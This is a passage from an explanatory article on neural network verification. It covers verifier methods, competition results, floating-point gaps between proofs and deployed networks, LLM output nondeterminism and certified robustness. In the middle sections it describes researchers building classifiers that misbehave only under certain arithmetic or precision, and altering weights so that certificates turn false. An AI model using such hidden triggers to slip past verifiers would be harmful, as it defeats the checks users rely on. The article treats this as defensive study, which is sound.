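If d is 1, these constraints force h to equal z. If d is 0, they force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0. For any fixed setting of the switches, the remaining problem is linear, and computers solve it quickly. Satisfiability solvers instead reason directly about the two cases of each ReLU, much as they handle "or" in logic. Both approaches are sound and complete in theory, but Szász and colleagues warn that the solvers may use numerical shortcuts that break soundness.

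There can be too many cases to check one by one. With 300 undecided neurons, each either on or off, there are 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can sometimes rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but not always.

Most leading verifiers now combine the two ideas in a method called branch-and-bound. The verifier first computes a bound that is quick to compute. If that bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into parts and tries again on each. In the example, suppose it cuts the range of x1 into four equal pieces. On the first piece, x1 lies between 0.9 and 0.95, so h1 and h2 lie between 0.8 and 1.05, and y is at least 0.8 − 1.05 + 0.3 = 0.05. The other three pieces give the same bound, so plain intervals now prove the property.

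The result depends heavily on which input the verifier cuts. If it cuts x2 instead, the piece that contains x2 = −0.1 still gives a lower bound of −0.1, however thin the slices are, because the lost information was about x1. According to Szász and colleagues, verifiers of this type differ mainly in how they choose their cuts and how they bound the pieces. A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. Once it has split on every undecided neuron, each piece is linear and can be solved exactly, so the method is complete given enough time.

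No known method is guaranteed to decide in a reasonable time whether a network has a counterexample to a property. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no one has a method that always finds them quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero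 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The claim "no input makes all these outputs zero" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was always fast would solve every such puzzle fast.

This result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random puzzles of this type with up to 100 letters. Four verifiers solved all 100.

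### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-known early case was ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It used a very large lookup table, which researchers tried compressing into 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. The five inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

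Katz's group wrote a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties. One is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not choose "clear of conflict". This property is more useful than local robustness because it covers a whole region of situations and concerns whether the network's answer is correct. Engineers could write it because every input has a physical meaning.

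The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

Even the proved properties concern one piece of advice at one moment. Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on a series of them, because each time the drone turns, the geometry changes and a network gives new advice. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with a model of how the aircraft fly. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. By then, researchers had been proving properties of the networks' outputs for five years without establishing that the system kept aircraft apart.

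### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the competition that supplied the ACAS Xu results for 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 report ranks 13 tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the total time for one benchmark is normally capped at six hours. α,β-CROWN, which uses branch-and-bound with fast linear bounds on a graphics processor, won in both years. The table shows its results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

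| Benchmark | Weights per network | Property | Time limit per task | Proved | Refuted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice across a region of encounters | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | Same class for a box around rephrasings | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
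| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | Local robustness, from one pixel to all | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A network's size alone does not reliably predict how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every property tested on the largest network, where some tasks let only one pixel change, but left 77 tasks unsolved on vision transformers with 1/2,000 as many weights. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. The other benchmarks include error bounds for networks that manage databases and the stability of a small drone's controller.

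α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. A deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries one round of bounds settled 46%. Neither figure estimates how often verification would succeed on a new problem, because people choose the tasks to suit a contest, shrinking networks so that tools can handle them and removing tasks that are too easy.

### When the verifier is wrong

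These proofs are reliable only if the verifier is correct, so researchers have begun to test verifiers too. This is difficult because, when no tool finds a counterexample, researchers can't tell whether a verifier's answer of "true" is right. The logic-puzzle benchmark avoids this problem by using puzzles already known to have or lack solutions. SoundnessBench, another benchmark, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find.

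Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in 2026. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one, on SoundnessBench. These totals overstate the number of false proofs because they also include missing or invalid counterexamples. A tool called Agate received 955 penalties, largely because a last-minute bug garbled the counterexamples it reported.

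The totals could also count false proofs as correct. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties were true, 77 more than the winner did. It received full marks there, although it had ten penalties on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where a standard search found a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The competition checks counterexamples by running them, but it does not yet require tools to supply proofs that another program can check. The organisers call such a requirement a longer-term goal. Until then, a "true" result from one of these tools deserves less trust than a theorem checked by the small core of a proof assistant.

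The second-place tool, Vibecheck, shows why this is becoming more pressing. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent. It had no penalties, but people who rely on it are trusting code that an AI system wrote.

Even when a verifier has no errors, the arithmetic on the machine that runs a network can differ from the arithmetic in the proof.

### How far away a language model is

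Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*), at least a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. They also rely on attention, the step that sets how much each word draws on the others. Attention multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, so it does not reduce to a list of on-or-off cases as ReLU does.

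Current work on language models therefore proves properties of their parts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Researchers often study such models through a stand-in, a simpler network that imitates one layer and whose active units people can label with a topic. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much the stand-in's output could differ from the real layer's when words in a sentence were replaced with synonyms. The limits were loose, especially in later layers. Retraining one stand-in tightened its limit by about 90%, but they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active units that the unit would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed.

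They did this one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They propose to link the layers by proving that every possible output of one layer falls within the range of inputs assumed for the next. For the GPT-2 layer they examined most closely, the assumed range was still about five times too small.

Other researchers have reached similar depths. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a method that certified 47.9% of its test queries about attention in GPT-2's second layer, for changes of up to 0.001, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, got further by changing the model. He removed one type of layer from a network of GPT-2's size, replaced some of its attention units with short programs and verified how the resulting model matches brackets and quotation marks. He notes that he did not verify the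 unmodified model.

Faster verifiers would help with all of this, but researchers would still need a property worth proving. Local robustness makes sense for pictures because changing every pixel by one shade should never change the answer. In language, a tiny change often should change the answer. For example, adding three letters turns "take this with alcohol" into "take this without alcohol".

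The safeNLP benchmark uses small classifiers that judge, for example, whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. Its designers rephrased each sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then checks every point in the box. Some of those points correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be something nobody could type. A rephrasing the designers did not think of may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The tools also do not verify the language model that produces the numbers.

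The property may also be false. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the inputs in which Ladner and Althoff swapped a single word for a synonym. A perfect verifier would have refuted robustness for those inputs, but it would not have shown whether the new predictions were worse.

Dolcetti and colleagues suggest other properties for systems that generate text and images, such as not plagiarising. That is closer to what people care about, but nobody has a formula for it that a verifier could use.

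### Proofs about average performance

The proofs so far cover every input in a region. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead proved that a network does well on average. Their theorems have the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l is the correct answer, M(t) is the model's output, f is a rule for scoring it, and E stands for the average. The aim is to find a high bound b with a short proof.

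"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy and takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. But the number of possible inputs multiplies by 64 with every extra number in the list, and the method is infeasible for a language model.

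The researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number in a list. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies the number it attends to most. Knowing this, a proof can examine only lists with at most three different numbers and establish that the model does at least as well on any other list as on the worst related case. This takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than checking every input separately, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A shorter proof, with 2^21 operations, guarantees only 70.2%.

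Accuracy is lost for the same reason that the interval proof failed. Parts of each network look like noise, with no pattern that anyone understands. The noise does little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for its parts combining in the worst possible way. In some of the shortest proofs, allowing for this worst case reduced the guaranteed accuracy almost to zero. Gross and colleagues regard the build-up of these worst-case errors as a main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

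Later work has extended the method to somewhat richer tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes meaningful bounds for networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds. It also describes an ongoing attempt to build proofs from crosscoders, tools that find patterns shared between layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) mentions related research that uses verifiers to find a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole over a region of inputs.

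For now these proofs are more useful for testing explanations than for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as a way to judge whether researchers understand a network, since a wrong or vague explanation yields a poor bound. To predict behaviour, people would also need the right scoring rule f and the right distribution of inputs. Both are obvious for a network that picks the largest of four numbers. For a chatbot, someone would have to write a rule that scores any reply to any message, and state how likely people are to send each message.

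## The network that was verified and the network that runs

Most neural network verifiers prove properties of a function on real numbers, where sums are exact. A deployed network computes with rounded numbers and adds them in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Either the rounding or the order can change the network's output.

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version, called single precision, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. If a machine computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right, it has to round the first sum, 16,777,217, to 16,777,216, so the final result is 0. If it computes 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 instead, it gets the correct answer, 1.

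A single neuron may add up thousands of products. Graphics processors (GPUs) split such sums among many small processing units, and how they split them depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. To add four numbers for one input, a GPU may have one unit compute a + b and another c + d, then combine the two. If four inputs arrive together, there is enough work for each unit to handle whole sums, so one unit computes a + b + c + d in sequence. The two methods can give results that differ in their last digits.

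*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) discusses this mismatch, which researchers call the implementation gap. The paper points out that even ONNX, the standard file format from which verifiers read networks, leaves room for disagreement. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, by saying that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

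### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two senses of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can give on the machine where it runs.

The local robustness problem therefore needs restating. Let E stand for the deployment environment, meaning the number format, the hardware, the libraries and the orders of addition they may use. Let r(x; E) be the set of results that the deployed network can produce for input x, where each result z lists the right class's lead over each of its rivals. The deployed verification problem is to prove that

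z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x; E) and every x that the machine can represent with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

The original problem had one result for each input. Here an input can have several, because the order of addition may change between runs. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because its proof then applies only to exact arithmetic, which the deployed network does not use.

Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes them theoretically sound, but it covers only the order of addition that the verifier follows. Suppose a verifier has to bound 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 in single precision. From left to right, the intermediate results are 2 and 16,777,218, both of which the format can represent exactly, so the verifier's lower and upper bounds are both 2. A machine that starts with 2^24 loses each 1 to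 rounding and gets 0.

If the verifier had followed the second order, its bounds would have been 0 and 4, which cover both answers. Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, bounds computed along the order that gives the lowest result are low enough for every other order. They also show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. More sophisticated methods such as zonotopes and CROWN have the same difficulty, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to intervals or something very similar.

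To see whether this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues built image classifiers that work normally in some environments and get almost everything wrong in others. One of them, running on a GPU, classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly in batches of ten but 0.11% when given one picture at a time. They then ran eight verifiers on such networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of the pictures they tried.

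All eight verifiers missed the bad behaviour when a change of precision triggered it. Of the three versions triggered by the order of addition, all eight caught the easiest, four caught the middle one, and none caught the best hidden. Szász and colleagues attribute the four catches of the middle version to luck. The best hidden version never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because people can rarely list every order that a complex system might use. That is a fair standard for a guarantee, although it gives little indication of how often such a failure would happen.

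### Accidents and attacks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already shown that rounding can defeat a verifier, even on networks nobody had tampered with. They took pictures on which MIPVerify had found the network robust and dimmed each one until it only just passed verification. Then they searched for a slightly altered version that the running network classified differently. They tried 32 pictures from each of two datasets on five common implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from one fast implementation with larger rounding errors.

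Jia and Rinard mainly exploited specially chosen pictures. Szász and colleagues instead made networks that can fail on almost any picture in the right environment. They also say that the earlier attack works only if the verifier and the network use different precision. Theirs can work when the precision is the same, because the order of addition alone can trigger it.

Neither experiment estimates how often rounding would break a certificate by accident. Murray (2026) comes closer in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, a study of a method that certifies an input if the correct class's lead m is greater than L·ε, where L bounds how fast the lead can shrink as the input changes. The certifier had a machine-checked proof and used exact arithmetic, so its own calculations had no rounding errors.

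Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for distances ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The distances people normally use for these networks are at least 70,000 times larger. At those distances, he searched around every certified test picture for another picture that the running network classified differently, and found none. The search could have missed some, but the result makes sense because rounding errors can overturn a certificate only if they exceed the margin by which the input passed, and most inputs pass by a wide margin.

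He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the mathematical function stayed almost the same. The altered network for handwritten digits classified 98.33% of test pictures correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 pictures at the normal distance, but now at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered versions of the other two networks, at least 2.5% and 7.9% were false. A person who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on such a certificate has much more reason to worry than a person who trained the network.

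Murray also offers a partial solution. Finding the exact worst order of addition may be hard, but a looser bound that covers every order is easy. If a machine adds n products w_i·x_i, then, leaving aside overflow and extremely small numbers, its error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) · Σ|w_i·x_i|,

where u is the largest relative error of one rounded operation, or 2^−24 in single precision. With 1,000 products, the factor in front is about 0.00006. Murray works out how these errors can build up through the layers, and certifies an input only if m − L·ε − E is positive, where m is now the lead that the machine computes and E bounds the total effect of rounding on the comparison. (This E is a number, not the environment.) The new check rejected every false certificate he had found.

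Murray's method also rejects many inputs that are probably fine. The share of certified pictures fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for handwritten digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Measuring the network in higher precision raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. In a 16-bit format, the same factor for 1,000 products is about 0.63, and the method certified nothing at all. It covers only simple networks on hardware that follows standard rounding rules. Still, it shows that sound bounds for any order of addition are possible for some networks.

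### One prompt, eighty answers

Large language models commonly run in 16-bit formats, and they generate answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

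A running network often doesn't give the same output each time it receives the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. Of the 1,000 responses, all were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Since each token depends on the ones before it, answers that have diverged rarely become identical again.

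A language model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how busy the server is. The server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how the GPU splits its sums. People often attribute the variation to GPUs finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data normally gets exactly the same result.

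In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects test results. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table shows standard deviations across the 12 configurations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. BF16 is a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, and FP32 is single precision.

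| Test | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 | Answer length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.04 points | 0.12 points | 2,774 tokens | 139 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench, easy (programming) | 1.67 points | 0.37 points | 5,508 tokens | 263 tokens |

A difference of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. When Yuan and colleagues turned the randomness back on and averaged 64 attempts per problem, the standard deviation between configurations fell to 0.37 points. The two models that do not write out long reasoning also varied much less, by under two points on AIME.

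So the average score is fairly predictable even though the exact answer is not. On MATH500, more than 90% of the problems produced at least two different answers across the configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues trace this to near-ties between possible next tokens. In one example, the next token was "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75%, and "have" in another, where the probabilities of the two words were 46.65% and 46.64%.

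This is a problem for anyone who wants to claim that a model never does something. A tester who sent the Feynman prompt once would have had a 99.2% chance of seeing "Queens", and might have concluded that the model always says so at temperature zero. That error is harmless, but if the near-tie is between refusing a dangerous request and starting to comply, a single test may miss the outcome that matters. A prediction about how often a model misbehaves across many requests is much less affected, provided that the tests use the same configuration as the deployed system or a representative mixture of configurations.

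### When the weights change too

Quantization stores a network's weights in fewer bits, so the network needs less memory and often runs faster. An ordinary 4-bit format has only 16 values, although the software usually scales them to fit each group of weights. Developers often quantize a network after training, and sometimes after other people have evaluated the original.

Quantization changes the mathematical function itself, unlike a change in the order of addition. The small network in the previous section computed y = h1 − h2 + 0.3, and y was always at least 0.1. Suppose someone stores its parameters in a format that can hold only whole numbers. The weights of 1 and −1 stay the same, but 0.3 becomes 0. Now y = 2·x2, which can be as low as −0.2, so the proved property is false. Real formats are more precise, but a proof about the original network does not cover the quantized one unless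 someone also bounds the difference between them.

Differential verification methods prove a limit on how far the outputs of two versions of a network can differ over a region of inputs. Murray notes that these methods assume exact arithmetic in both versions, so rounding remains a separate problem. The alternative is to verify or test the quantized network directly, which is usually better for a language model because nobody can yet verify the original in full.

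An attacker could also exploit a change of format. One of Szász and colleagues' networks got 98.11% of pictures right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Szász and colleagues changed the precision of the calculations and did not quantize the weights, but in both cases evaluators need to examine the version that will run, in the format it will use.

### What the remedies cost

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order by storing every number as a whole number of tiny steps, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the variable. Someone has to check that it does, as the binary search bug showed. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding weights and intermediate results coarsely enough that the verifier and the running network agree exactly. Binarized networks, the extreme case, use only two values, and their verification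 can be both sound and complete. The main drawback is that developers have to build or convert the network for this arithmetic and may lose accuracy. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones.

For language models, most work has gone into making answers repeatable. Batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that each perform one operation, add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used them to get 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the kernels, or 42 after some improvements.

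The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues report that batch-invariant kernels increased the time per generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut a server's maximum text output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that output fell by 56% when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

Newer methods try to avoid most of this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but process each prompt alone, then pad every later batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes. With this method, a generation step takes 32.6 milliseconds. *LLM-42* generates text in the usual way and checks every token afterwards. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a variant that needs less computation because it checks only tokens whose top scores are nearly tied, which are the ones rounding can change.

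Higher precision also helps, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With this method, answers to fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 problems differed between configurations.

Repeatability makes a test result more informative, because the tested answer is the one users will get. It would also help verifiers, since bounds that follow a known, fixed order of addition can be practically sound. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also do not promise repeatability across changes in hardware, kernel version or number format, so an ordinary upgrade can alter the answers.

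A more thorough approach is to verify the code that runs the network instead of the mathematical function. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. One test used SoftSign, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, its value never falls as x rises. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 when x is 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is 15.00000286. Software verifiers can in principle catch this because they model the machine's arithmetic.

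In practice the tools did badly. Over 912 test programs, they gave the correct verdict 11% of the time on average, a wrong one 3% of the time, and no verdict the rest of the time. They could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time, and the largest network had only 170,000 weights. AI systems that write proofs may do better, as they have with ordinary compiled programs.

Verified GPU kernels would cover another step between the verified network and the one that runs. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (2026), reports that the company SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's GPUs, in Lean to prove kernels correct. Such proofs could rule out programming errors and establish the order in which a kernel adds its numbers. They would still depend on assumptions about the chip and about the software that translates PTX into the chip's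 instructions. Fonseca describes an announcement, so it is too early to say how much effort the proofs will take or how many kernels they will cover.

For a network from a trusted source, with ordinary margins and the same weights in testing and in use, rounding is probably a smaller worry than whether anyone proved the right property. Murray's experiments suggest that a certificate for a typical input would very rarely fail because of rounding. But an adversary who can choose the weights can make such failures as likely as they want in an environment they can predict. Anyone who accepts weights from strangers therefore needs a verifier that accounts for the machine's arithmetic, or a reason to trust the supplier.

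## Small changes to the input

Attackers, cameras and the weather change a network's input, unlike rounding errors, which change only its calculation. A proof of local robustness predicts a network's behaviour in use only if the changes to its input stay within the distance the proof covers.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. For every picture and every network they studied, they found one that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

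Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise has much less effect. Networks that classify handwritten digits got every digit wrong after adversarial changes of about 0.06, but still classified about half of them correctly under random noise of size 1, which made the digits barely legible to people. Examples made for one digit network also caused errors in others, between 2% and 87% of the time depending on the pair, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

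Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Suppose a neuron multiplies n inputs by weights and adds up the results. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change now pushes the sum the same way, so it moves by

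ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 brightness values. If ε is one grey level (1/255) and m is 0.01, the sum moves by 5.9. If the attacker chose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel, and the sum would typically move by about ε · m · √n, or 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, another image classifier, by moving each value about as far as the smallest step an image file can store.

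The arithmetic shows that linear behaviour is enough to create adversarial examples, but it does not show that linearity causes them in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more in adversarial directions than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that a network is nearly linear between a picture and its altered version. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews rival explanations, including rare "pockets" of error that random sampling almost never hits, and patterns that do help to tell classes apart but are easily disrupted. Under any of these explanations, testing a network on random variations of a picture gives little warning of how it will handle the worst one.

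Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. It cut one network's error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Many later defences seemed to work until somebody designed a stronger attack, which led researchers to look for proofs.

### A proof from random noise

Exact verifiers do not scale well to large image classifiers. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a procedure for doing this.

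1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. Every brightness value gets its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on each noisy copy and count how often it gives each class.
3. Answer with the most common class.
4. From the counts, work out a number p such that, with high confidence, the network gives the top class on at least a fraction p of all possible noisy copies. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

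Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that leaves a fraction p of a bell curve below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about 2.33 for 0.99. The certified radius is the distance from the picture within which the majority answer provably stays the same. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, not the largest single change.

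The proof finds the worst case among all networks that assign the top class to a fraction p of the noisy copies of a picture. Shifting the picture by a distance d shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. The top class loses the most copies when the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so the top class keeps its majority even in the worst case.

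With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A shift of 0.1 could cut the top class's share from 90% to 81% at worst, and a shift of 0.32 could cut it to 50%.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to pick the top class and 100,000 more to estimate how often the network chose that class, which kept the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%. The randomness comes from the algorithm, as in Rabin's test for primes, so this bound holds for any image. The theorem also assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. However, the guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy copies, so someone who deploys the network alone to save time does not get it.

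The certificates did not greatly understate the classifier's robustness either. Cohen and colleagues attacked certified pictures with changes larger than the certified radius, and succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the radius and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

### What fits inside the radius

A radius of 0.32, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, limits the combined change across the whole picture. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by about 0.2 of a grey level, which is too small for an image file to store. The same radius allows larger changes to fewer values, such as 82 grey levels for one value, 26 each for ten, 8 each for 100 or 2.6 each for 1,000.

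The table shows how far some more ordinary changes move a picture of this size.

| Change | Distance | Multiple of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by one grey level | 1.5 | 5 |
| A full-height vertical edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel | 26 | 81 |
| A sticker 50 pixels square changes the values under it by 100 grey levels | 34 | 106 |
| Typical random noise with σ = 0.25 | 97 | 303 |

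The certificate does not cover making the picture one grey level brighter, a change nobody would notice. More agreement among the noisy copies would not solve this, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius for σ = 0.25 is only about 0.95.

In the last row, the network classifies most of the noisy copies correctly even though they lie 300 times further away than the certified radius. This is possible because the copies lie in random directions, while the certificate has to hold in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. A network with a small certified radius can therefore still behave well under much larger changes, although the certificate doesn't prove that it will.

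### Rotation, blur and stickers

A better approach to natural changes is to certify them directly. Suppose a system rotates the picture by random angles with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, instead of adding noise to its pixels, and the network gives the top class 90% of the time. The formula for R then gives a radius of 12.8 degrees. This result depends on two rotations in a row equalling one rotation by the sum of their angles. That is only nearly true for real pictures, because each rotation has to estimate values between pixels, so a complete proof must also bound the resulting errors.

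*GSmooth* (2022) extends this idea to transformations that do not combine as neatly, such as a blur that imitates zooming. It reports that accuracy under attack was always higher than the certified accuracy, as it should be if the proofs are right.

Stickers need a different method, because their content can be anything. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published one that hides all but a narrow vertical strip of the picture, classifies what is left, and repeats this for every position of the strip. Each classification counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes wins. If the picture is 224 pixels wide, the strip 20 and the sticker 30, the sticker can touch only 49 of the 224 strips. It can move at most 49 votes from the leading class to a rival, so no sticker of that width can overturn a lead of more than 98 votes.

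These certificates cover recognisable changes, such as a turned camera or a sticker on a sign, so they are much more useful for prediction than a certified radius of 0.32. Each one still covers only the transformation its designers chose. A proof about rotations up to 12.8 degrees does not apply to a picture rotated by 5 degrees and also blurred.

### Fog and frost

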